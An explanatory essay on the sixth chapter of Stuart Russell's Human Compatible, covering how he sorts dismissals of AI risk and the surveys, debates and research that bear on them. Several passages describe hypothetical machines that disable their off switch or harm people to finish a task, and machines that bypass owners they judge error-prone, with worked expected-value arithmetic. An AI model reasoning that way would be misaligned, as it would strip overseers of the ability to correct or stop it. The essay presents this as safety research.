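# Stuart Russell's catalogue of denial and deflection in the debate about AI risk

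## The chapter and how it sorts dismissals of AI risk

Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) is about how people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves. In its sixth chapter, "The Not-So-Great AI Debate" (pages 145 to 170), Russell sorts the reasons that scientists, executives and commentators have given for not worrying about losing control, and answers them one at a time. The chapter is about superintelligent AI, meaning a machine that makes better decisions than humans in nearly all tasks that matter.

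Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. With Peter Norvig he wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995, which became the field's leading textbook. His standing matters because many of the people he argues with in the chapter are fellow AI researchers. In *Book Review: Human Compatible*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2020) valued the book partly as proof that top scientists now think AI safety is worth writing about. According to an article in Air Mail, Russell has been describing AI as both an opportunity and a threat since the 1990s.

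### The danger Russell has in mind

The "standard model" is Russell's name for building machines that optimise a fixed objective that humans supply. The machine searches for the actions that best achieve the objective and gives no weight to anything else. Russell grants (p. 172) that this worked well while machines were stupid and acted on a small scale, because someone who had put in the wrong objective could usually switch the machine off, fix the mistake and try again. He expects people to lose that ability as machines become more intelligent and act on a larger scale.

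Russell gives a small example in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), an article for *Scientific American*. A robot's only instruction is to fetch coffee. If it plans badly, it just fetches the coffee, but if it plans very well, it considers everything that could keep the coffee from arriving, including a person pressing its off switch. Disabling the switch raises the chance of success, so the best plan includes disabling it. Russell says the plan might even include killing anyone likely to interfere. Staying switched on is an instrumental goal, something an agent pursues because it helps with almost any other goal, so the robot doesn't need a survival instinct to pursue it.

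Two of Russell's labels fit this case. The King Midas problem is the danger of giving a powerful machine an objective that leaves out things people care about. Like Midas, the owner got exactly what she asked for, but her request for coffee left out everything else she cares about, such as other people's lives. The gorilla problem is whether humans can keep control of machines more intelligent than they are, which gorillas failed to do with humans. The owner faces this problem once she tries to stop a robot that plans better than she does. Russell holds (pp. 154–155) that solving the King Midas problem also solves the gorilla problem, because a machine with the right objective never comes into conflict with people. This is why he asks for a different way of designing AI rather than a ban.

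Russell had given the King Midas problem a more general form in 2014, in a passage that AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* reproduces. If a system optimises a function of *n* variables but the objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*, the system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. Its objective doesn't count damage to those variables, so it will do any amount of damage to them for even a tiny gain. Russell's essay "The Purpose Put into the Machine" (2019), in the collection *Possible Minds*, gives the example of a machine with the task of de-acidifying the oceans, which might use up the oxygen in the atmosphere as a side effect because its objective includes only acidity. The general claim needs the word "often" because the machine would have no reason to use oxygen if doing so did nothing to reduce acidity.

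### Moonshine, and the earlier lists

Russell had been answering dismissals for about five years before the book came out. "Of Myths and Moonshine", from 2014, was his contribution to a discussion on the website Edge.org. *The Myth of AI* (Lanier, 2014) began the discussion. In it, Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and musician, argued that fear of an AI takeover re-creates old religious ideas and distracts from real harms, including the unpaid use of human translators' work in translation software. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the technology writer Kevin Kelly also took part, and Russell disagrees with all three again in the book. In 2014 he complained that many contributors were rebutting weak arguments, such as the idea that machines will spontaneously become conscious and evil, and ignoring the stronger case made by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro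 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

The word "moonshine" in the title comes from Ernest Rutherford, a world authority on radioactivity. On 11 September 1933 he told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The next day, in London, the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction driven by neutrons. In March 1939 Szilard demonstrated neutron-induced fission in uranium, and he later recalled going home that night with very little doubt that "the world was headed for grief". Brooks had suggested that superhuman AI might be centuries away. Russell replied that experts sometimes call a thing impossible only hours before someone has the idea that makes it possible.

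Russell retells the story in almost every later version. It is a clear case of a leading expert being confidently wrong about what could be done. It is a poorer guide to timing, because Szilard had his idea within a day but the demonstration took another five and a half years. One dramatic case also doesn't show how often experts who said "impossible" turned out to be right. Russell acknowledged in 2014 that none of it proved AI would end the world, and wrote that no proof was needed, only a convincing argument for "a more-than-infinitesimal possibility".

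The catalogue proper began as lecture slides. For *AI: The Story So Far*, a 2016 talk at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute colloquium, Russell listed nine "reasons not to pay attention", each with a one-line retort. In *Provably Beneficial AI*, slides for a conference in January 2017, he added a tenth, that mentioning the risks might be bad for funding. The *Scientific American* article deals briefly with four dismissals: that we can seal the machine behind a firewall, that we can work with it in teams, that we can switch it off, and that it will never happen. The *Possible Minds* essay answers seven, under the heading "1001 Reasons to Pay No Attention". Much of the material hardly changes between versions. For example, Russell answers "it's too soon to worry" with an asteroid that is due in 2066 in the slides, 2067 in the essay and 2069 in the book.

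All of these earlier versions are flat lists, in which "it'll never happen" and "we can just switch it off" are two items among others. Russell first sorted the entries in the book, where he also added a few new ones, including the proposal to merge with the machines.

### Three kinds of "but"

Russell writes that when technical audiences first meet these ideas, their reactions begin with "But, but, but" (p. 145). He sorts these reactions into denial, deflection and instant solutions. Denial is the claim that the risk is not a real problem. People who deflect accept that the risk is real but argue against acting on it or mentioning it, saying that the problem is unsolvable, that other things matter more, or that silence is wiser. An instant solution is an oversimplified fix, introduced with "Can't we just...".

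The table lists all thirteen entries. Russell takes examples for three of them from the first report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a long-term project at Stanford University.

| Kind | Entry | The claim in brief | Whom Russell cites | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Instantly regrettable remarks | Calculators beat humans at arithmetic and did not take over the world, and four more of this type | Well-known AI researchers, whom he declines to name | 146–147 |
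| Denial | It's complicated | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing | Kevin Kelly | 147–148 |
| Denial | It's impossible | Nobody will ever build superhuman AI | AI100 report | 149–150 |
| Denial | It's too soon to worry about it | Human-level AI is decades away | AI100 report; Andrew Ng, machine-learning researcher | 150–152 |
| Denial | We're the experts | The worry comes from people who do not understand AI | Oren Etzioni, Allen Institute for AI; *Popular Science*; David Kenny, IBM | 152–154 |
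| Deflection | You can't control research | A ban on AI research could not work | Nobody by name | 154–156 |
| Deflection | Whataboutery | What about the benefits of AI? | Oren Etzioni; Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook | 156–157 |
| Deflection | Silence | Talking about the risks does harm | AI100 report; Robert Atkinson, Information Technology and Innovation Foundation; Steven Pinker | 158–159 |
| Instant solution | Switch it off | People can always cut the power | Alan Turing, who raised the idea in 1951 | 160–161 |
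| Instant solution | Put it in a box | Let the machine answer questions and nothing else | AI safety researchers' work on "Oracle AI" | 161–163 |
| Instant solution | Work in human–machine teams | AI will assist people, not replace them | David Kenny | 163 |
| Instant solution | Merge with the machines | Join brains to computers | Ray Kurzweil, futurist; Elon Musk | 163–165 |
| Instant solution | Avoid putting in human goals | Without drives such as self-preservation, AI is harmless | Yann LeCun, Facebook; Steven Pinker; Rodney Brooks | 165–169 |

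Russell places a short section on tribalism (pp. 159–160) between deflection and the instant solutions. Tribalism is the habit of taking sides for or against a technology, so that any concession to the other side counts as betrayal. The table has no row for it because Russell treats it as an explanation of the dismissals rather than a dismissal itself.

The boundaries between the three kinds are loose, and Russell himself does not always keep to them. In October 2019 *IEEE Spectrum* ran a shorter version of the chapter, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, in which he introduces all the responses as "various forms of denial". "Switch it off" appears near the top, described as perhaps the most common response among AI researchers, and he then moves on to "other forms of denial". In the book he classes the same proposal as an instant solution and takes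 a friendlier tone, saying that many people, "myself included", reach for an easy fix of this sort once they grasp the problem (p. 160).

Part of the explanation is that Russell uses "denial" in both a wide and a narrow sense. At the end of the book's fifth chapter (p. 144), he lists four possible responses to the prospect of superintelligent machines: retreat from AI research, denial, mitigation and resignation. He says the rest of the book deals with denial and mitigation. In this wide sense, everything in chapter 6 is denial, and the magazine version uses the word the same way.

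The book's narrower sorting works better for "switch it off". Anyone who proposes cutting the power has conceded that a machine might do something worth stopping, so the remaining question is whether the remedy works. Other entries fit less well. People who say "it's too soon" often accept that there may be a real problem later, which puts them close to deflection. LeCun's position, as Russell quotes it, is that AI systems will have no destructive urges unless somebody builds them in, which could be either a fix or a denial that anything needs fixing.

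### What Russell claims for the chapter

Russell allows that there could be reasonable objections to the view that badly designed superintelligent machines would be a serious risk, but writes, "I have yet to see such an objection" (p. 146). He invites readers to contribute to a better debate. Near the end he criticizes the "skeptics", his term for those who argue that the risk from AI is negligible (p. 169). In his view, they have failed to explain why superintelligent AI would necessarily stay under human control, and have not even tried to explain why nobody will ever develop it.

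The book's own evidence suggests that the second charge is too strong. Twenty pages earlier (p. 149), Russell reports that several philosophers have revived old arguments that machine intelligence is impossible, in order to show that humanity has nothing to fear. Those arguments may be bad, but they are attempts to prove impossibility. The two demands are fair to make of someone who calls the risk negligible, since it is hard to be that confident without believing either that control is assured or that the machines will never exist. They have less force against someone who thinks the risk is real but modest.

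Russell's thesis is limited, which makes it easier to defend. Alexander points out in the review that Russell argues for much less than Bostrom did in *Superintelligence* (2014). Russell's argument requires only that AI will at some point become smarter than humans if the technology keeps advancing, and that this may be worth worrying about. Nothing in the chapter depends on a machine improving itself overnight. Alexander is hardly a neutral judge, though, because Russell opens his discussion of denial with a quotation from Alexander's blog, *Slate Star Codex*, and closes the chapter with another.

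In the closing quotation (pp. 169–170), Alexander jokes about how little sceptics and believers disagree. Both sides, he writes, seem to think that nobody should panic or try to ban AI research and that a couple of bright people should probably start on the preliminary aspects of the problem, but sceptics stress the first point and believers the second. Russell calls this a brilliant summary and recommends getting on with the work. He says he would welcome an irrefutable objection, perhaps in the form of a simple and foolproof way to control AI, but he thinks one is about as likely as a simple and foolproof solution for cybersecurity.

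The joke understates the gap, at least in Russell's case. Ten pages earlier (p. 160) he asks for "reshaping and rebuilding the foundations of AI", and in the *IEEE Spectrum* version he writes that the standard model must be replaced. A sceptic could agree to fund the couple of bright people and still reject these changes.

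## Denial and deflection: the arguments and Russell's replies

The first entry in *The Not-So-Great AI Debate* is a group of five anonymous remarks that Russell thinks hardly need refuting (pp. 146–147). He answers the one about calculators by saying that arithmetic is not intelligence. Another researcher noted that nobody worries about black holes materialising near Earth, although they too would end the species. Russell replies that if most of the world's physicists were working to make such black holes, we would ask them whether it was safe.

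Both replies succeed. The second also works against other comparisons between AI and far-fetched disasters, because companies are spending heavily to build superhuman AI and nobody is trying to bring about the other disaster. But because the researchers are anonymous, readers can't look up what they said before and after, as they can with the named entries. For AI100, that context makes a difference.

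### Kevin Kelly and the chimpanzee

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, wrote in 2017: "Intelligence is not a single dimension, so 'smarter than humans' is a meaningless concept." Russell agrees that intelligence is not a single dimension (p. 148). Google's search engine and the Go program AlphaGo have almost nothing in common, so it makes no sense to call one more intelligent than the other. But he objects to Kelly's conclusion. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for strings of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning "smarter than a chimpanzee" is meaningless too. Russell calls this "cold comfort" to chimpanzees, who survive only because humans allow it.

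The reply works because Kelly's conclusion doesn't follow from his premise. If intelligence has many dimensions, one creature is smarter beyond dispute only when it does at least as well on every dimension. Humans don't pass that test against chimpanzees but control the chimpanzees' future anyway, so a machine wouldn't need to pass it to control humanity's. The example doesn't show which abilities give control, or whether machines will have them.

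Russell went further in June 2020, when he debated Steven Pinker on a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). Pinker doubted that there is any single power called "intelligence" of which a machine could have more. Russell began with Go, where machines already make better decisions than any human, and listed the ways the real world is harder. A Go player sees the whole board, knows all the rules and chooses from a couple of hundred moves, a couple of hundred times. A person sees only part of the world, has to learn its rules, and must direct some 600 muscles, perhaps ten times a second, in plans that last for years. Russell argued that if researchers can remove Go's simplifications without making the decisions worse, they will have a machine that outperforms people in general, without needing a single scale of intelligence. He called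 this conceivable but did not go as far as calling it plausible.

Pinker's objection was better than Kelly's. He argued that a machine can learn about the physical world only by experiment, at whatever speed the world allows, and that human reactions are chaotic. The complexity that stops engineers from foreseeing every failure should therefore also stop a machine from becoming superintelligent in the way the scare stories require. Russell agreed that no machine could predict a person's life a century ahead, but he said that a system could have serious global consequences without anything like that ability, just as humans got the better of chimpanzees without it.

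### Did AI100 say superhuman AI was impossible?

In 2016 the AI100 panel wrote that "there is no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". Russell writes (p. 149) that, to his knowledge, this was the first time serious AI researchers had publicly said that human-level or superhuman AI is impossible. He compares the panel to cancer biologists who announce that they have always known there would never be a cure. He complains that the panel gives no argument, and asks what evidence could show that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain.

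The sentence comes from the overview of AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), in a paragraph that starts by calling the frightening AI of films and novels fictional. The sentence begins "Unlike in the movies", and the panel was contrasting film robots with the AI that people already use. The panel also wrote "probably", which Russell quotes but leaves out when he restates the claim. A few pages later, the panel describes the difference between a calculator and a human brain as one of "scale, speed, degree of autonomy, and generality", not of kind. It is unlikely to have written that if it thought machines could never match the brain. The panel also calls machines with long-term goals of their own unlikely "in the near future", a qualification that would be odd if it thought them impossible. The technology news site GeekWire took the report to mean that readers could forget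 about a robot uprising "at least for the next 15 years".

Russell therefore overstates what the panel claimed. He is right that it gave no argument for "probably even possible", and the phrase is careless enough to mislead. His question about arrangements of atoms answers Kelly better than it answers the panel. In an endnote (p. 302), he quotes Kelly asking what evidence there is "that the limit is not us". It would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had stopped exactly at the physical limit. But intelligence beyond ours could be physically possible and still be centuries away, so the remaining question is timing.

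### Too soon to worry

Andrew Ng compared worrying about superintelligent AI to "worrying about overpopulation on Mars", and later changed Mars to Alpha Centauri. Russell first replies (pp. 150–152) that those who worry never claimed the danger was close. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that his argument didn't depend on a coming breakthrough. Second, Russell argues that the right time to start depends on how long the solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. He also rejects the comparison with Mars, because nobody is moving billions of people there, whereas researchers are working hard to build more capable AI. He suggests that a closer parallel would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

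To illustrate the second reply with invented numbers, suppose it takes 25 years to learn how to control superintelligent AI, and there is a 10% chance that it arrives within 20 years. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, work that starts today has a 12.3% chance of finishing too late, and work that starts in ten years has a 16.8% chance. Waiting ten years therefore adds 4.5 percentage points to the risk of being unprepared, though being unprepared would not necessarily lead to catastrophe. Waiting adds this risk even though, on the same assumptions, the arrival of superintelligent AI doesn't become more likely than not for about 130 years.

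A good sceptic will deny the calculation's assumption that a year of work now is worth as much as a year of work later. Astronomers know how asteroids move, so they can design a defence decades ahead. Nobody in 2019 knew what a superintelligent machine would look like inside, and if work done without that knowledge is useless, starting early doesn't produce a solution any sooner. Starting early also takes able people away from other problems. Pinker told Russell that "we are misallocating our worry budget", and named climate change, pandemics and nuclear war as better uses of it.

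Russell's remarks on the podcast give this objection some support. He doubted that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had what general intelligence requires. For example, he said such systems couldn't usefully acquire knowledge by reading a book. Today's leading models are deep-learning systems that get most of their knowledge from text. If Russell could misjudge the technology in 2020, safety researchers working years earlier could easily have prepared for the wrong kind of system.

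Still, some of the problem doesn't depend on the design, because Russell's point that an optimiser will sacrifice whatever its objective leaves out applies to any machine built on the standard model. People who prefer to wait also need a warning that comes early enough. Oren Etzioni proposed some in 2020. According to *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, his "canaries" included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and machines that pass limited versions of the Turing test. One of those tests used Winograd schemas, sentences containing a pronoun that a reader needs common sense to interpret. Language models mastered them within a few years. A canary of that sort is little help if preparation takes 25 years. Etzioni had also told the online magazine Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a scale of 50 to 100 years, which is closer to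 Russell's position than to Ng's.

In June 2020 Russell said he would be "reasonably confident saying by the end of this century" for the arrival of superintelligent AI, and that most experts expected it sooner, around the middle of the century. Forecasts in late 2026 give much earlier dates. "'It's Soon'" (The Free Press Journal, October 2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. "Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot" (Digg, November 2026) reported the forecast of his co-founder. The dates aren't directly comparable with Russell's, because both men are forecasting roughly human-level AI and he was talking about something beyond it. Both also work for a company that sells AI. Even so, it is now hard to justify comparing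 the problem to overpopulation on Mars.

Short forecasts also change what the numerical example implies. If the machines are three years away and preparation takes 25, starting today is not enough, and the remaining option is to delay their arrival. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape.

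### Who counts as an expert

Etzioni also supplied Russell's main example of the claim that worry comes from ignorance (p. 152). He wrote that people had feared every new technology because they didn't know what it would do to them. His examples ranged from the weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms to "today's fear of killer robots". *Popular Science* contrasted "genuine A.I. researchers" with the spooky stories of Elon Musk. Russell points out that all four researchers the magazine interviewed had called the long-term safety of AI an important issue.

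The Luddites were English artisans who resisted machinery in the early nineteenth century. In 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse". Russell replies (p. 154) that this makes Luddites of Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, Marvin Minsky and Bill Gates, and that nobody calls nuclear engineers Luddites for wanting to control the fission reaction. He also cites Alexander's *AI Researchers on AI Risk* (2015), which lists researchers who had raised concerns, including David McAllester, who considered it inevitable that machines would learn to design better versions of themselves.

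These names refute the claim that only ignorant people worry, but they don't show what most experts think. Anyone can assemble a list, and Turing died in 1954 and Wiener in 1964. Surveys are better evidence, though Etzioni and Russell had already argued over two of them in 2016.

Etzioni had asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, when they expected superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 fellows answered, a response rate of 41%.

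| When will superintelligence arrive? | Share of the 80 fellows |
|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 0% |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded in *MIT Technology Review* that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They pointed out that Etzioni hadn't asked about threats. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", and Etzioni had counted him among the unworried. Dafoe and Russell wrote that the same figures could have been reported under the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

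Bostrom, by contrast, had asked the hundred most cited AI researchers about outcomes. According to Dafoe and Russell, more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. This is much better evidence on the disputed point, although only 29 of the hundred replied, and worried researchers may have been more likely to respond.

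In his reply of 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said both sides agreed that data was needed and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and that "time will tell" on the rest. He didn't address the objection that his survey had never asked about a threat. Dafoe and Russell clearly had the stronger argument, because a person can expect superintelligence in 2050 and still fear it.

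In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues put the question directly to a much larger group, 2,778 authors from leading AI conferences and journals, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Most also thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but the results rule out the idea that experts as a group see nothing to fear.

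In September 2026, 22 researchers, some of whom build AI systems, publicly warned that self-improving AI could escape human control and, in the extreme case, cause human extinction. Jeong (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대*, reported for the South Korean news site iNews24 that the group included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic and a vice-president of Meta.

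### Can anyone control research?

The first deflection is that a ban on AI research could never work. Russell replies (pp. 154–155) that the objectors have imagined the ban. He writes that those who discuss the King Midas problem "generally avoid proposing that AI research be curtailed" and ask only for attention to badly designed systems.

He then points to genetics as a precedent for stopping a line of research. In the early 1970s, biologists began to worry about recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another. Two meetings at Asilomar in California, in 1973 and 1975, led to a moratorium and then to safety rules that matched the precautions to the danger of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded nearly all basic medical research in the country, made these rules a binding condition of its funding. Its guidelines later ruled out funding for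 changes to the human germline, the genes that people pass on to their children, and more than fifty countries made such changes illegal. When He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genomes of human embryos, two of which had led to live births, there was an international outcry.

Russell calls the lesson of germline editing "mixed" (p. 156). Scientists gave up something with huge potential, and the work did not move underground or to countries without rules. But germline editing is easy to identify, needs special equipment and human subjects, and belongs to a branch of medicine that regulators already watched closely. General-purpose AI has none of these features, and Russell wrote that nobody had yet found a plausible form for a regulation to curtail AI research.

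Russell's remark that people who raise the risks don't ask for curbs is no longer true, even of Russell himself. He signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. In October 2025 he signed the institute's Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Russell said at the time that this was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. But it would stop the work until the conditions were met, which is what the sceptics object to.

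This is less of a reversal than it looks, because Russell had already left room for restraint if the danger came close. When his research centre asked in 2018 what people would do if they knew superintelligent AI was less than a decade away, he answered that he would persuade developers to "hold off" on general-purpose agents (p. 162). In 2020 he told Pinker that early warnings would probably lead to "very strong restrictions on further development".

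The entry now needs a different answer. In 2019 Russell could say that the sceptics were attacking a proposal nobody had made, but today he has to show that the proposal could work, and his own chapter lists reasons why the genetics precedent may not carry over. He also has more support to cite than he had then. The 22 researchers want companies to report how far they have automated their research, regulators to place permanent inspectors inside them, and some means of halting work that fails safety standards. Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that even Altman, the head of OpenAI, now says "we are going to need limits" on how fast and how far AI may improve itself. None of this settles how to enforce a limit on a company or country that refuses it.

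### The benefits of AI

Etzioni complained that "doom-and-gloom predictions" overlook AI's potential to prevent medical errors and car accidents. Mark Zuckerberg said that people who argue against AI are arguing against safer cars and better diagnoses. Russell calls this whataboutery and gives two replies (p. 157). First, if AI had no benefits, nobody would be building it, so there would be no danger to discuss. Second, if developers don't deal with the risks, "there will be no benefits". Nuclear power lost some of its benefits this way after its accidents.

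The first reply is enough to show that benefits don't cancel risks. Dafoe and Russell add that Bostrom, whom Etzioni criticizes, looks forward to a "jubilant use of humanity's cosmic endowment" if people succeed in controlling AI. The second reply goes too far, since AI can help a doctor today even if no one solves the control problem.

The benefits also matter more once somebody proposes a pause. Asking for safer designs leads to few deaths, but a long delay might lead to many. Pinker mentioned on the podcast that road accidents kill about 1.25 million people a year, many of whom autonomous vehicles might save. Russell called such gains a "tiny footnote" to what superhuman AI could do, and hoped that it could raise everyone on Earth to a good standard of living. The more good he expects from the technology, the more he should expect people to lose from a pause. A pause may still be worthwhile,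 because people can recover from a delay but not from extinction. That depends on the size of the risk, which Russell doesn't assess in the whataboutery entry.

### Keeping quiet

The last deflection Russell lists is the advice to say nothing about the risks. His first example is again AI100, whose panel warned that approaching AI "primarily with fear and suspicion" would slow it or drive it underground, and so impede work on safety. The same report says "a vigorous and informed debate" about how to steer AI is urgently needed, and recommends more money for research on security, privacy and social effects. The panel was objecting to a tone, so it is a poor example of people who want silence. Robert Atkinson, who heads the foundation behind the Luddite Award, is a better one. Russell sums up his message as "Don't mention the risks; it would be bad for funding", and replies (p. 158) that if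 nobody knew about the risks, nobody would fund work to reduce them.

Pinker has argued that the "culture of safety in advanced societies" will remove the serious risks of AI, so raising alarms is unnecessary and harmful. Russell answers that a culture of safety consists of people pointing out how things could fail and then preventing those failures. He writes that relying on this culture while telling those people to be quiet is like saying that no one should call an ambulance after a hit-and-run because someone else will.

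When Russell and Pinker debated this in 2020, Pinker said he supported testing systems and anticipating failures. He objected to stories in which engineers give a machine one crude goal and control of the planet without testing it first. He thought no engineer needed a warning against that. As an example of the harm alarm can do, he said fear of nuclear power had kept countries from using a technology that would have helped against climate change.

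Russell replied that testing is weaker than Pinker assumed. Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of multiplications, he said, and still missed a fault in the circuit. He also recalled Yann LeCun of Facebook telling him that only extremely stupid people would give a powerful system the wrong objective and deploy it worldwide. When Russell asked about Facebook's practice of optimising for clicks, LeCun said the company had dropped it years ago because "it was the incorrect objective".

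The anecdote is good evidence against Pinker's confidence in engineers, since Facebook, a rich and capable company, made the mistake he thought too stupid to need a warning. It is weaker evidence that AI could cause extinction, because Facebook noticed the error and could change the objective. Pinker conceded that he had perhaps "overestimated the common sense of the AI community", but he still thought the extreme scenarios too remote to belong to ordinary safety engineering.

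They disagreed less about the odds of catastrophe than their argument suggests. Russell said he didn't find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, because people would probably get early warnings and act on them. He too was counting on a culture of safety, but one that depends on somebody giving the warning.

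## "Can't we just switch it off?" and other quick fixes

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined keeping intelligent machines "in a subservient position" by turning off the power at strategic moments. But even if this worked, he said, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". Russell argues that switching the machine off won't work (p. 161), because a superintelligent machine will already have thought of the off switch and taken steps to protect it.

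### Why a machine would protect its off switch

A machine may disable its off switch even if its only goal is to finish its task. Suppose it always chooses the plan with the highest expected score. It scores 100 for finishing the task and 0 for failing, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 90% of 100, or 90. If disabling the switch lowers its score by 1 point but guarantees that it finishes, it scores 99, so it disables the switch.

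As with the coffee robot, this calculation puts no value on the machine's own existence. Russell sums up the point in *Overly Intelligent AI*, the book's fifth chapter: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" (p. 141). A machine that has been switched off can't cure cancer or calculate the digits of pi either. Like survival, money, computing power and knowledge are instrumental goals.

Disabling the switch raises the machine's expected score only if doing so uses up fewer points than the chance of shutdown multiplied by the value of the task, a product of 10 in this example. If the chance of shutdown were 1%, disabling the switch would leave the expected score unchanged. If interfering with the switch carried a 15% chance that people would notice and shut the machine down for good, the expected score would be 84, and the machine would do better to leave the switch alone. A more capable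 machine would be less likely to get caught, so an off switch that works on a weak machine is poor evidence that one will work on a strong machine.

As a quick fix, the logician Moshe Vardi proposed giving the robot the goal "fetch the coffee while not disabling your off-switch". Russell replies (p. 203) that the robot could obey this and still surround the switch with a moat full of piranhas. He compares such prohibitions to tax law, which still has loopholes after thousands of years of attempts to close them. He thinks a machine is safest when it wants to defer to people, just as taxes are most reliably collected from people who want to pay them.

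### A machine that is unsure what people want

To make a machine that leaves its off switch working, Russell proposes giving it one objective, to satisfy human preferences, and leaving it uncertain what those preferences are. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +60 or −60 to the machine's owner. Acting at once is worth 0 on average, and so is doing nothing. But the machine can also explain its plan and wait for the owner, who knows whether the action is good. She allows it if it's worth +60 and stops it if it's worth −60, so the result is 60 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 30. The machine therefore does better by leaving the switch working, because the owner's decision reflects information the machine lacks.

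*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, proves the general result. If the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad, and the human always chooses rationally, waiting for the human's decision is better than either acting or switching itself off. The gain from waiting is the expected harm of acting without permission or the expected benefit lost by doing nothing, whichever is smaller. In the example, both are 30.

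The result depends heavily on what we assume about the owner. Suppose the machine is 90% sure that the action is good. Acting at once is now worth 48, and deferring to an owner who never errs is worth 54. Deferring to an owner who makes the wrong choice 20% of the time is worth only 42, so the machine bypasses her. In this simple case, it defers only if her error rate is lower than its own doubt about the action, here 10%.

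Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence. They point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't show the child a big red off switch. That makes sense for toddlers, but a superintelligent machine might have reason to rate every adult's judgment below its own, and if it were wrong about that, nobody could correct it.

Russell acknowledges (p. 201) that the confidence could be misplaced. If a machine starts out certain that its owner values paperclips at between 25 and 75 cents, and she really values them at 12 cents, it will end up certain that the value is 25 cents. It will then behave much like a machine with a fixed, wrong objective. He advises designers never to rule out any possible preference in advance, and says he knows of no working system that meets this standard. Designers also can't just make the machine as uncertain as possible, because Hadfield-Menell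 and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes it useless. They also noted that the human's decision is the machine's only source of information in their model. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide.

Later work has both supported and weakened the result. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) found that when the human is imperfectly rational, a machine will keep its off switch only if it has some uncertainty. But uncertainty isn't always enough. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), again with Russell as a co-author, dropped the assumption that the human knows everything the machine knows.

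In one example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version its code was written for. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the pair's best average payoff is 1. If it asks only about the newer code, which can crash the computer, and runs the older code without asking, the average rises to 1.75. So an assistant can do better by sometimes acting without asking, even when it shares the person's aims and she is perfectly rational. Giving the person more information can also make the assistant ask less often.

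Russell also writes (p. 197) that uncertainty about the objective is "essential" for ensuring that people can switch the machine off. This is too strong, because other researchers have proposed different ways to ensure it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal to design machines with no preference between longer and shorter runs of activity. Such a machine would have no reason to put effort into resisting shutdown, however sure it was of its objective. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that Thornley's design may reduce performance, and offers a method that works for any goal. It also points out that Russell's result assumes a machine that is already trying to serve a human's interests, and nobody has worked out how to build one.

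### Boxes, teams and mergers

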